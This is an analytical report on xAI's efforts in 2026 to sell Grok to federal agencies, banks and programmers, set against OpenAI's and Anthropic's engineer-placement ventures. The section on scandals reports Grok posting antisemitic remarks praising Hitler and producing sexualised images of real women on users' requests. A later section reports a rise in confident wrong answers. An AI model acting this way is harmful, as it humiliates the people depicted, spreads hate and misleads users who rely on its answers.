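Claude's removal followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over the limits on what Claude would do. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OPM, the State Department, the Treasury, and Health and Human Services complied within days. The order was unrelated to Claude's performance or to visits from a rival's engineers.

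Grok wasn't a replacement either, according to OPM. FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure* reports that OPM spokeswoman McLaurine Pinover said the agency had not added Grok and Codex because of Claude's removal and that the work on them was "already underway". The dates and details support her. OPM had Claude only in a sandbox, a closed area for testing, but listed Grok as already in regular use. The agency added Google Maps and the iPhone in the same update, which suggests it was bringing an old list up to date.

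xAI's engineers may have helped OPM set up Grok, since the GSA agreement offered their services, but Pinover said only that the agency was always looking for the best tools. Nor did Grok become OPM's main assistant. In May a spokesperson told Reuters that staff there most commonly used Microsoft Copilot.

On 26 March a federal court in California paused the president's order, and GSA restored Anthropic to its earlier status. Competing suppliers could therefore lose any advantage the order had given them.

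The Treasury comes closer to a real switch. About 100 of its engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code. After the order, they moved to Codex and Google's Gemini and began testing Grok. A spokesman told FedScoop that the migration had "proceeded easily", so Grok would presumably be as easy to replace.

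## Wall Street firms test Grok, and why large buyers hesitate

By May 2026, the investment firms Apollo Global Management and Valor Equity Partners and the bank Morgan Stanley were using Grok internally, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Races to Get Wall Street Firms to Use Grok Chatbot* (2026). Apollo and Morgan Stanley used it alongside other suppliers' models, whereas Shift4 planned to drop a rival's model for Grok. Bloomberg Law also reported that financiers rarely used Grok, even though some banks had signed up.

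xAI wanted more revenue before SpaceX's stock-market listing in June. It was offering finance firms Grok subscriptions and access to its computers, according to PYMNTS's *xAI Pursues Finance Sector Growth Before SpaceX IPO*, which summarises Bloomberg's report. xAI suggested using Grok to gather internal information for performance reviews, and to draw on data from X. The X data suits a trading floor, where a post about a factory fire can move a share price within minutes. A performance review might need emails, client notes and managers' comments, which a bank would be reluctant to give a new supplier.

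### The three firms' ties to Musk

Valor was a customer with close ties to Musk's companies. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, has sat on SpaceX's board since 2010 and sat on Tesla's from 2007 to 2021. He controls about 4% of SpaceX through various funds, the largest disclosed holding after Musk's, according to Bloomberg's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026).

Valor also leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary. Fortune (2026) dates the three leases to October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026, and the payments in SpaceX's prospectus total $20.2 billion. Valor received $1.9 billion of that in the first four months of 2026. A thousand Grok seats at $30 a month each would cost Valor $360,000 a year, which is about what it received every half hour during those four months.

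Valor also paid about $1 million a year for X's data in 2024 and 2025. It bought the data through X's API, which didn't require Grok.

Morgan Stanley has long been the bank closest to Musk, as Semafor notes, and was a lead bank on SpaceX's listing. In October 2025 Musk made Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley executive, finance chief of both xAI and X. Armstrong had helped Musk buy Twitter, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Names Ex-Morgan Stanley Banker CFO of xAI, FT Says* (2025).

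Apollo has helped to finance Musk's AI hardware. *Wall Street Is Being Asked to Take Part of SpaceX’s $40 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Apollo and Goldman Sachs were offering investors pieces of the financing for SpaceX's AI chips. That was six months after the Grok trial became public, but Bloomberg had already described the firms testing Grok as having ties to Musk's businesses.

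Such ties may persuade a company to try a supplier's product, as Isaacman's may have done at Shift4, but they don't give an analyst a reason to use Grok every day. One would expect low use if the firms had signed up partly to please an important client.

### Subscriptions for SpaceX's bankers

On 3 April 2026 the New York Times reported that Musk was requiring banks and other advisers on the SpaceX listing to buy Grok subscriptions. Four people told the paper about the requirement, which also covered law firms and auditors, according to TechSpot. Three of them said some banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars and had begun building Grok into their IT systems. Reuters's summary of the report describes the spending as annual. Musk also asked the banks, less firmly, to advertise on X, according to Engadget's *Banks working on the SpaceX IPO reportedly have to subscribe to Grok*.

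JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America declined to comment on the Reuters report, and Musk, SpaceX and Morgan Stanley did not respond. The lack of a denial doesn't confirm the report, since banks seldom discuss their clients in public. But Reuters had four sources, which is a fair number, and their account is consistent with Bloomberg's report in May that some banks had signed up for Grok. Engadget goes further, guessing that all five lead banks and two law firms were installing Grok.

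The banks had a good reason to agree. They could earn more than $500 million in fees from the listing, according to PYMNTS. Suppose one bank expected $80 million of that and agreed to pay $20 million a year for Grok. It would be $60 million ahead after the first year even if none of its staff used it.

At $30 a month each, $20 million a year pays for about 55,000 seats. If only 5,000 people used Grok regularly, the bank would be paying $4,000 a year for each of them, compared with $360 for a single seat. A large client would negotiate its own price, but low use would still make each regular user expensive, and a finance department looking for savings would notice.

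Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, messaged Musk directly on X while banks were competing to lead SpaceX's IPO. The message helped draw attention to the bank's commitments to Musk's businesses, including xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman CEO Slides Into Musk’s DMs During Bid to Lead SpaceX IPO* (2026). Goldman had also led a $20 billion loan to SpaceX in March, and the prospectus listed it first among the banks.

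If the Times was right, xAI won these subscriptions because banks wanted work on SpaceX's listing. They are therefore almost no evidence that sending engineers works, even if xAI's engineers later helped to install Grok. Renewals would usually be a better test, but SpaceX still has business to give out, such as the chip financing in November, and a bank might keep paying for Grok to help it win that work.

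### A sales group of about a dozen people

Elsewhere, xAI had to sell Grok on its merits, with few salespeople. The Information reported that xAI's corporate sales group, then about six months old, had grown to more than a dozen people. Morgan Stanley and Palantir were already clients. But the big clients were generally running small tests, each worth between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million, according to two people who had worked for xAI. If Techzine has its value right, Shift4's contract was near the top of that range.

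A bank paying $20 million a year would be spending at least twice what the largest of those tests cost. The gap suggests that the price depended more on the listing than on the product. If Morgan Stanley began its test before Musk made his demand, the test would be better evidence that the bank wanted Grok.

xAI's inexperience in selling to big businesses was holding back many potential customers, The Information reported. A bank's purchasing department expects a supplier to have an auditor's report on its security, references from similar clients, and a contract that says who pays if something goes wrong. It may also send a questionnaire with hundreds of questions. An experienced seller has most of the answers ready, while a new one has to interrupt its engineers to get them. Suppose each large sale takes a quarter of one person's time for a year. Fourteen people could then handle 56 at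 once, and many of those would come to nothing.

Sending an engineer can make up for some of this, because clients need references less when they see a tool working on their own records. But an engineer can't approve the legal terms or vouch for xAI's finances.

### Accuracy on long financial documents

A general dislike of AI probably doesn't explain why a bank would hesitate over Grok, since banks were not slow to adopt AI in general. LaCapra's *How Wall Street Firms Are Warming to AI* reports that Goldman had more than 1,000 programmers using AI and planned to extend it to all 12,000 of its engineers by the end of 2024.

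A bank first needs to know whether the model reads documents correctly. Suppose a company has promised lenders to keep its debt below 4.5 times its yearly earnings. It owes $940 million and earns $200 million, a ratio of 4.7, so it seems to have broken its promise. But an amendment 200 pages later raises the limit to 5 for a year after any acquisition, and the company bought a competitor in March. A model that misses the amendment will report a breach that never happened, and the bank may complain to a good client by mistake.

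Small error rates also add up. If a model gets each figure right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, a table of 50 figures will be entirely correct only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per figure, that rises to about 95%. A bank can measure the error rate by giving the model old loan agreements that its lawyers have already summarised and counting the differences between the two sets of summaries.

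xAI was still working on these skills when the trials took place. In March it was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). They were to teach it to reason about such things as leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already owe a lot, and securities made by bundling those loans together. By May xAI was also training Grok to read documents and Excel spreadsheets and to build financial models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already introduced tools for financial analysts by March, as PYMNTS notes, so xAI was asking banks to try a newcomer.

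Grok later improved at similar work. Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, easily beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of legal tasks, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). It can also read a 300-page agreement (roughly 200,000 tokens) for about 40 cents at its listed price of $2 per million tokens. Having a lawyer check the answer costs far more, so a bank should be willing to pay extra for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

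### Where the data goes

LaCapra writes that banks were slow to move to cloud computing because they were nervous about keeping customers' data on other companies' servers. AI suppliers raise the same worry, and they might also train a future model on a bank's files. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so a confidential merger plan could in principle appear in an answer to somebody else.

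xAI tried to settle both worries in its workplace versions, Grok Business and Grok Enterprise, starting with the promise not to train on customers' data. Grok Business cost $30 per seat a month and was meant for smaller teams. It could search a company's files on Google Drive, but an employee would see only what she already had permission to open. Its answers cited the files they drew on, which makes a mistake like the one about the loan amendment easier to catch.

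Grok Enterprise added controls that large companies usually demand. Employees could log in through their company's own system, and companies could tie access to their staff lists so that people who left would lose it. xAI also offered an optional "vault" that kept a client's data apart from other clients' and encrypted it with keys that the client controlled. If the client withdrew its keys, the stored data would become unreadable.

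The vault protects stored files better than it protects files in use. Grok has to read a document to answer questions about it, so the bank still has to trust xAI's computers while the model is working. The bank would also want the contract to say which country the computers are in, how long xAI keeps each conversation, and which xAI staff may look at one. The promise about training applies to the business products, so it doesn't help if an employee pastes a client's accounts into a personal Grok account at home.

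xAI's own staff had an odd experience with private documents. Early in 2026 the company asked employees to hand over their tax returns as training data and offered $420 to those who did. Two months later it had not paid, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026). The employees had a choice, and the episode didn't involve customers' files. Still, a buyer who is relying on xAI's promises about data might wonder why it was slow to keep a small one to its own people.

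### Whether xAI will last

A bank that builds a model into its lending department expects to use it for years. In guidance from 2023, US bank regulators expect a bank to examine an important supplier's finances and plan how it would manage without that supplier.

The loss of xAI's co-founders and Musk's talk of rebuilding gave such a bank plenty to examine, and also drew investors' attention. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter arguing that, because of them, SpaceX might need to test whether xAI's assets were still worth the value recorded in its accounts. The letter complained that SpaceX had not discussed doing so.

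On the other hand, SpaceX's money made xAI much less likely to run out of cash. The more realistic danger for a client was that Musk would change direction and move the engineers to something else. A bank can limit the damage by keeping a second supplier ready, as Apollo and Morgan Stanley were in effect doing.

### Antisemitic posts and sexualised images

Grok had caused two scandals by the time Wall Street firms tried it. Even with a backup supplier, a bank can't easily undo the embarrassment of its first choice.

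In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and apologised. It blamed a change to the software that fed Grok its instructions, not the underlying model. The change, which led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users, was live for about 16 hours before xAI removed it.

That explanation would only partly reassure a corporate buyer. A company that connects to Grok through an API writes many of its own instructions, so it might never have seen the fault. But the incident showed how much a small, unannounced change can alter a model's behaviour. It also showed that the link with X, which Shift4's chief executive had given as a reason to choose Grok, supplies toxic material as well as fresh information.

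The second scandal came just as xAI began selling workplace versions of Grok. Around the start of 2026, X users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it often did. On 6 January, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The next day, eight days after Grok Business launched, Hinchliffe (2026) wrote in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk's xAI* that xAI had not got Grok's problems under control. xAI then limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and a few days later X said it had blocked all users from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

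SpaceX's prospectus mentions investigations into allegations that Grok made explicit images of people without their consent and sexualised images of children, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. SpaceX also told investors that Grok's looser modes, called "Spicy" and "Unhinged", increased its legal and reputational risk, as Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* reports. It had set aside about $530 million for lawsuits, in part over the images, slightly more than the revenue xAI had expected for all of 2025.

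This matters more for some uses of Grok than for others. A bank that uses it to read loan agreements can switch off image generation, and its customers may never learn which model it uses. The risk is greater if customers deal with Grok directly, as they do at Starlink. Even if the tool is internal, employees may object to working with a product that people have used to humiliate women.

xAI added new safeguards to Grok 4.7 in September. The model set records on LatchBio and HackerBench, which test whether a model blocks requests for malicious biology research and for cyberattacks, according to Deutscher. Neither benchmark covers antisemitism or sexualised images, so a bank worried about those would have to run its own tests.

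## Coding, where Grok was behind, and the purchase of Cursor

Shift4 kept Claude for its programmers, which shut xAI out of one of the most valuable uses of AI in business. Programming suits AI better than most office work because a computer can check much of the result. A model that changes a program can run the program's tests, read the error messages and try again, but it has no similar way to check a letter it drafts to a merchant. Companies also pay programmers well, so a tool that saves each of them a few hours a month easily covers its cost.

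Much of this work now goes through coding agents, software that lets a model open a company's files, edit them and run commands, so it can work on a task for many minutes without help. Anthropic's agent is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. The two companies have captured the market with these tools, according to The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Suppliers want programmers as customers because coding agents process so much text. Grok 4.5, which xAI released in July 2026, used an average of 1.9 million tokens per coding task in tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis (*SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth*, 2026). One programmer could use as many tokens in five or six tasks as the company in the earlier example needed to sort 20,000 customer messages.

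### Dividing the work between suppliers

Shift4 could drop ChatGPT and keep Claude because the two were used for largely separate jobs. Its programmers work in code, while its support and marketing staff use a chat window or a program that an engineer has built for them, so replacing the chat window doesn't change the programmers' tools.

Using two suppliers means a second contract and a second security review, and Shift4 buys less from each, which weakens its case for a discount. But it gets the better model for each job, and it can switch to the other supplier if one raises its prices. The arrangement also helps a newcomer such as xAI, because a client can try Grok on one task without giving up anything it relies on, though the client can also keep Grok confined to that task for years.

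How long a client keeps a supplier depends partly on what it would have to rebuild if it switched. A chat window is easy to replace, because an employee who moves from ChatGPT to Grok loses little besides her old conversations. Switching the model in a program that uses a standard API takes a little more work, mostly to repeat the tests.

Cloud companies have made that kind of switch even easier. In August 2026 xAI put Grok 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to the list of releases published with SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026). These services offer models from several suppliers, so a client that already uses one of them can try Grok or drop it with little trouble.

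A coding agent is harder to replace because a team builds its habits around it. At a payments company, the programmers might tell the agent to store every fee in whole cents and never to edit the code that connects to the card networks without a second person's approval. The security staff decide which files it may open and which commands it may run. Over time, the programmers learn how large a job they can give it and which mistakes to look for. The written rules will work with another agent after some editing, but the security staff have to review the permissions again and the programmers have to learn which mistakes the new agent makes.

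xAI has been adding features of this kind to Grok Build, its own coding agent. Since September, Grok Build has kept notes on a project's conventions and decisions and read them back in later sessions. That saves programmers from repeating themselves, and it also gives them more to lose by leaving.

The difficulty of switching can be overstated. The Treasury's engineers gave up Anthropic's coding tools after the president's order, and the department says they did so without difficulty. If Shift4's programmers could switch as easily, Claude was hard to displace there mainly because it was better, and xAI could win them over by improving Grok.

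### Musk's own engineers were using Claude

In March 2026 xAI had little to offer for coding. It had released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, in August 2025, but Grok Build, its equivalent of Claude Code, did not appear until 25 May 2026, two months after Lauber's interview, and then only as an early test version.

Some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026). Some xAI staff were also using other companies' AI for coding, including Claude. Meanwhile, xAI had spent months trying to persuade businesses to write code with Grok.

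The sources were anonymous and spoke of "some" engineers, so the habit may not have been widespread. Still, it is more damaging than a refusal from an outside company. SpaceX's engineers didn't have to convince a wary purchasing department, could get help from the people who made Grok, and had an obvious reason to please Musk. They were most likely reluctant because Grok wasn't good enough, as Bloomberg's sources said.

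It also suggests a limit to what xAI could achieve by visiting clients, because an engineer at Shift4's office can't make Grok write better code.

Specialists, too, were paying Grok little attention. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) named eleven models and model families released since early February. The list, which ended with "and more", omitted Grok but included Composer, a model from Cursor, the company SpaceX had just arranged to buy.

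### What $60 billion bought

Cursor makes a program for writing and editing code with an AI model's help. According to The Batch, it first sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and later trained its own. In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor, and it went ahead with the purchase in June, soon after listing on the stock market. The sale had apparently not closed by the second week of July, when The Information still called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary".

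The $60 billion price was almost a quarter of the value SpaceX had put on all of xAI in February. It equaled 12,000 contracts of $5 million, the figure used earlier as an example for Shift4, and a sales team of a dozen people would not have signed that many.

The purchase gave SpaceX a company whose product was already used by programmers in teams and large businesses. SpaceX can offer those customers other products without first having to win them as clients. In September, for example, xAI gave companies with a Cursor enterprise contract two free weeks of Grok Bot.

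Cursor customers won't necessarily use Grok, though, because they can change models without giving up the tool they are used to. People who came to Cursor to use Claude may leave if xAI pushes Grok too hard, and Anthropic and OpenAI have less reason to help a toolmaker owned by a competitor.

Cursor's records of how programmers use it may be worth more to xAI than its customer list. When a programmer asks an agent for a change, the agent opens some files and proposes an edit, which the programmer accepts, corrects or rejects. Training on millions of these sessions teaches a model which edits people keep. xAI had few such records because Grok was weak at coding and few programmers used it, and the lack of records made Grok harder to improve. Buying Cursor was a way to get the records without first attracting more programmers to Grok.

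Cursor's engineers also knew how to make a coding model cheap to run. According to The Batch, their Composer 2.5 cost an average of 44 cents per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. On Cursor's own test, Composer scored 63.2% and Opus 64.8%.

### Training Grok 4.5 together

The two companies released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, they trained it on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, which recorded how people and agents worked with code. They also included research papers, scientific problems and office work to make the model useful outside programming.

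The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The problems must have answers a computer can check, and they must be hard, because a model learns nothing from a task it always gets right. Engineers described each problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the practice environments. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build without the agents.

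Musk announced on 28 June that SpaceX and Tesla were testing Grok 4.5 privately, and said early results were close to those of Claude Opus and perhaps better (IANS, *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla*, 2026). After the launch, he called it "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.7 (Wheatley, *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic had by then replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8. Musk didn't say whether the engineers who preferred Claude had changed their minds.

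Grok 4.5 did well on independent tests. It scored 76 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which combines several kinds of programming task. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 77 and OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol at 80. The results on Cursor's own test are less reliable because an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally ended up in the training data. Cursor disclosed this and left the test out of its announcement.

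Grok 4.5 was also more likely to guess than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose from 35% to 52%, but the hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%. That rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Out of 100 questions, the older model got about 16 wrong and Grok 4.5 about 26. A programmer who asks how an unfamiliar piece of software works would get more correct answers from Grok 4.5, but also more confident mistakes.

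### A year of coding tasks

xAI's main argument to businesses was price. Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million of output. Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25, but OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was cheaper than Grok at $1 and $6, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

List prices don't settle what a job will cost, because some models need far more tokens to finish it. Take a company with 50 programmers, each of whom gives an agent four tasks a day for 250 days, or 50,000 tasks a year. At the average costs that Artificial Analysis measured in July, the company would pay:

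| Model and agent | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost of 50,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 1.9 million | $2.49 | $124,500 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.2 million | $5.07 | $253,500 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 7.2 million | $11.80 | $590,000 |

Cost divided by tokens used was about $1.31 per million for Grok and 82 cents for GPT-5.5, although Grok's list price was over 60% lower. This is probably because agents keep rereading the same files, and suppliers give large discounts on repeated text. Grok was still cheaper overall in this test because it used less than a third as many tokens as GPT-5.5.

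Choosing Grok over Claude would save the company $465,500 a year, before the cost of failed tasks. If each failure takes an hour of a programmer's time, at $100, the saving would cover 4,655 extra failures, or about nine in every 100 tasks. The two models' scores in July were only one point apart, so on these figures Grok was much better value.

A client with harder code might find a larger difference. Many programmers also use these tools on a subscription, as Artificial Analysis points out, so their employers would save less.

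### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August at the same list price. It had trained the new model for longer and used Grok 4.5 to rewrite many of the worked examples. On a broad index that covers office work, science and coding, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Claude models.

Grok was further behind on harder programming tests. The benchmark table in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) shows it losing to both rivals on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, a result xAI had no motive to invent. The makers of Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, published an independent comparison on 2 September (Ruby on Rails, 2026). They gave each model 21 programming tasks and ran each task three times.

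| Test | Grok 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 12 August | 61 | 61 | 63 (Opus 5), 62 (Fable 5) |
| DeepSWE 1.1, xAI's table, 12 August | 65.9% | 73% | 70% (Fable 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, xAI's table, 12 August | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% (Fable 5) |
| Ruby on Rails tasks, 2 September | 83% | 84% | 92% (Opus 5 and Fable 5.1) |

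Claude's nine-point lead in the Ruby on Rails test amounts to about six of the 63 attempts, so some of it may be luck. In the example above, Grok's saving disappeared at about that difference. Claude was also getting cheaper, with Fable 5.1 finishing all 63 attempts for $75, compared with $146 for Fable 5. As Claude's cost falls, fewer extra failures are enough to erase Grok's saving.

Easy tests can make models look more alike than they are. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on an older version of Terminal-Bench, in line with the leading models, but trailed them by eight points on version 3.0. This is why firms that run such tests keep replacing them with harder ones. As a result, scores from different months are often not comparable.

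By early December, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* scored the model at 31 on a revised index, below the median of 43 for models in its price range. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 50, apparently on the same scale. Grok 4.6 had not gotten worse, but in four months it had fallen from among the top models to below average.

xAI had replaced it by then. Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, still at $2 and $6, with a new base model and tougher reinforcement learning. It cost an average of $4.69 per task on Cursor's test, less than GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5.1, as Deutscher reported. SpaceX ran both rivals at settings that favour quality over cost, though, and it owned the company that wrote the test. Grok 4.7 scored below GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, on a test of chip design.

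Competing models had also improved since August. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on a new version of the broad index, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which Grok 4.6 had matched a month earlier, scored 47, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It also ranked Astra and Fable 5.1 joint first for coding agents.

### Whether Shift4 still needs Claude

Asked on X on 10 November whether the coming Grok 4.8 would beat Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said it wouldn't and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). He expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months. Buyers have reason to be careful with that forecast, since xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In early December, Grok 5 was still not out and Grok 4.8 was in testing.

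Musk has an incentive to promote Grok, so his answer is good evidence that Anthropic was still ahead. But xAI has closed much of the gap since March, when it had no coding agent on sale. Shift4 could now reasonably save money by giving Grok its routine programming, such as small fixes and tests.

The saving may be smaller than it was in July. By October OpenAI was charging $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic had cut the price of its newest Opus model to $4 and $20. For difficult changes to software that moves $209 billion a year, token prices hardly matter next to the cost of a mistake, and Claude remains the safer choice. Shift4 could test this by giving both agents a few hundred bugs its programmers have already fixed.

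## How OpenAI and Anthropic send their own engineers

OpenAI and Anthropic were already placing engineers with clients when xAI began trying to win those clients. On 16 March 2026, four days before the article about xAI, Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) reported that OpenAI was close to a deal with TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital to get more companies to use its software. These are private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money, try to make them more profitable, and usually sell them after a few years. By mid-May, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced a separate business for this work, backed by about $5.5 billion in total.

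### OpenAI's team and the Deployment Company

OpenAI had two forward deployed engineers at the start of 2025 and 52 by the end of the year, according to *Forward Deployed Engineering for Enterprise LLM Deployments* (ZenML, 2025), which summarizes an interview with Colin Jarvis, the team's head. The team had grown to about 140 people by August 2026 (Ojstersek, 2026, *Inside OpenAI’s Forward Deployed Engineer Role*). New recruits can expect to spend about half their time at a client's site, or about 80% in Japan. A client usually gets one to five engineers for months or even years, according to *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司* (赵), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

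Jarvis told Ojstersek that OpenAI wants to keep this team fairly small so it can focus on learning what clients need and telling the researchers. OpenAI intends most of the growth to happen at the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, which it announced on 11 May. DeployCo started with more than $4 billion and 19 partners, including investment firms, consultancies and IT contractors. TPG leads the group, but OpenAI (2026) says it owns a majority of DeployCo and controls it.

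DeployCo got many of its engineers by buying their employers. Its first purchase, the British consulting firm Tomoro, was to bring about 150 engineers and other specialists who had worked for clients such as Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*). Ojstersek put DeployCo's staff at about 200 in August.

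The investors who put up the $4 billion took less risk than the sum suggests. OpenAI offered them a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% a year for five years, according to PYMNTS's *AI Firms Send Engineers to Rescue Enterprise Pilots*. On $4 billion, that would be $700 million a year. With that guarantee, the investors have to believe that OpenAI can pay, but they need much less confidence in what its forward deployed engineers will achieve.

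### How an investor's company becomes a client

OpenAI says DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. A private equity firm usually controls the boards of the companies it owns, so one executive at the firm can introduce DeployCo to dozens of chief executives who have good reason to take the meeting. xAI had to approach each company separately or rely on Musk's connections.

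A private equity firm with a stake in DeployCo can profit from that stake and from any improvement at the companies it owns. The second profit may be larger. If buyers pay ten times yearly earnings for a company, a tool that adds $1 million to its earnings adds $10 million to its price. The firm therefore has a reason to stop its companies from buying a tool that doesn't work, so their use of DeployCo is better evidence of demand than Starlink's use of Grok.

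Even if all 200 of DeployCo's staff were engineers working in teams of four, they could serve only 50 clients at once, or one in 40 of the businesses its partners sponsor. 赵 reports that in July DeployCo was still choosing its first clients and planned to favour companies that had long worked with OpenAI. OpenAI's best-known successes therefore come from its older, in-house team.

### One engineer at BBVA

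The Spanish bank BBVA originally wanted to automate writing credit documents, a job its staff did once a year for each borrower. OpenAI's engineers proposed a tool that would reassess the risk weekly or even daily, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices*, an interview with Arnaud Fournier, DeployCo's technology chief. If a war disrupts a shipping route, for example, the bank can quickly see how much it has lent to companies that depend on that route.

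BBVA staff had worked on a credit-risk tool for months before one OpenAI engineer helped them rebuild it. The engineer added a group of AI agents that only checked the other agents' work. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to Fran Martínez López, who leads the reform of BBVA's risk department. Zhao doesn't say how long the engineer stayed or how the bank defined accuracy.

If the first agents get 60 of 100 answers right, and the checking agents correct half of the 40 mistakes without spoiling any good answers, the total rises to 80. The checking costs extra because the model has to read much of the same material again. Even then, one answer in five is wrong, so a loan officer can't rely on the tool alone.

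The figure is more credible coming from the client than from OpenAI. But American Banker's *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI* reports that BBVA is also one of DeployCo's investors, so the bank has an interest in DeployCo's reputation. The visit also may not explain the whole result, because BBVA would have received a better model even if the engineer had left. Fournier told The Decoder that the BBVA tool improved sharply between GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.5 because OpenAI's researchers worked on weaknesses that the engineers had reported.

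OpenAI has much more to gain from BBVA than a fee for one engineer. OpenAI says the collaboration is expanding to 120,000 employees in 25 countries. At the $30 per seat per month assumed earlier, 120,000 seats would cost $43 million a year before any discount. Revenue on that scale would justify lending out an engineer for a long time to protect the account.

### Three years at Morgan Stanley

OpenAI has worked with Morgan Stanley, one of the firms that later tried Grok. In 2023 the bank's financial advisers had trouble finding what they needed in its research reports, so OpenAI and the bank built a tool that searches the reports and uses GPT-4 to answer advisers' questions from the passages it finds.

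The basic tool worked within six to eight weeks, but the advisers trusted it only after another four months of trials and corrections, according to ZenML. 98% of them eventually adopted it, and use of the research reports tripled. In 2026 Jarvis told Md Nur, in *Double-clicking on why forward deployed engineers will be key for agentic AI*, that over 98% of adviser "teams" actively used the assistant. A team might count as a user if only one member opens the tool, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Neither figure measures whether the advisers' clients got better advice.

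Even so, Morgan Stanley has kept the tool for about three years, while xAI's work at Shift4 began only in late 2025. The four months of trials suggest that a supplier should stay on after a successful demonstration. Having the tool didn't stop Morgan Stanley from testing a competitor, Grok, in 2026.

OpenAI also gained trust gradually at a European chipmaker, where engineers were spending 70% to 80% of their time fixing bugs and keeping designs compatible. OpenAI's team spent weeks on site and built an agent that at first only investigated bugs and wrote up what it found. Once the staff trusted those reports, the agent began to propose fixes, and later it needed a place to test them. ZenML reports that by late 2025 the divisions using the agent were 20% to 30% more efficient, against a target of 50%.

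At least one result that OpenAI advertises comes from a client's own technology rather than from OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI's page about the Deployment Company says that its work with John Deere, the tractor maker, helped farmers cut their use of chemicals by up to 70%. But in OpenAI's *AI helps John Deere transform agriculture* (2025), the Deere executive Justin Rose credits that reduction to See & Spray, a Deere machine that uses 36 cameras to find weeds and spray only those. Deere uses OpenAI's models to help farmers set up the machine and work out why it has gone back to spraying the whole field. That may help more farmers achieve the reduction, but measuring how many would require a comparison group.

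### Anthropic's engineers and Ode

Anthropic announced its own venture on 4 May, a week before DeployCo. *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and other consultancies lead projects at the world's largest companies, while the new firm serves mid-sized ones, such as community banks and regional health systems, which can't build AI tools themselves. Engineers from Anthropic's Applied AI team work alongside the new firm's staff.

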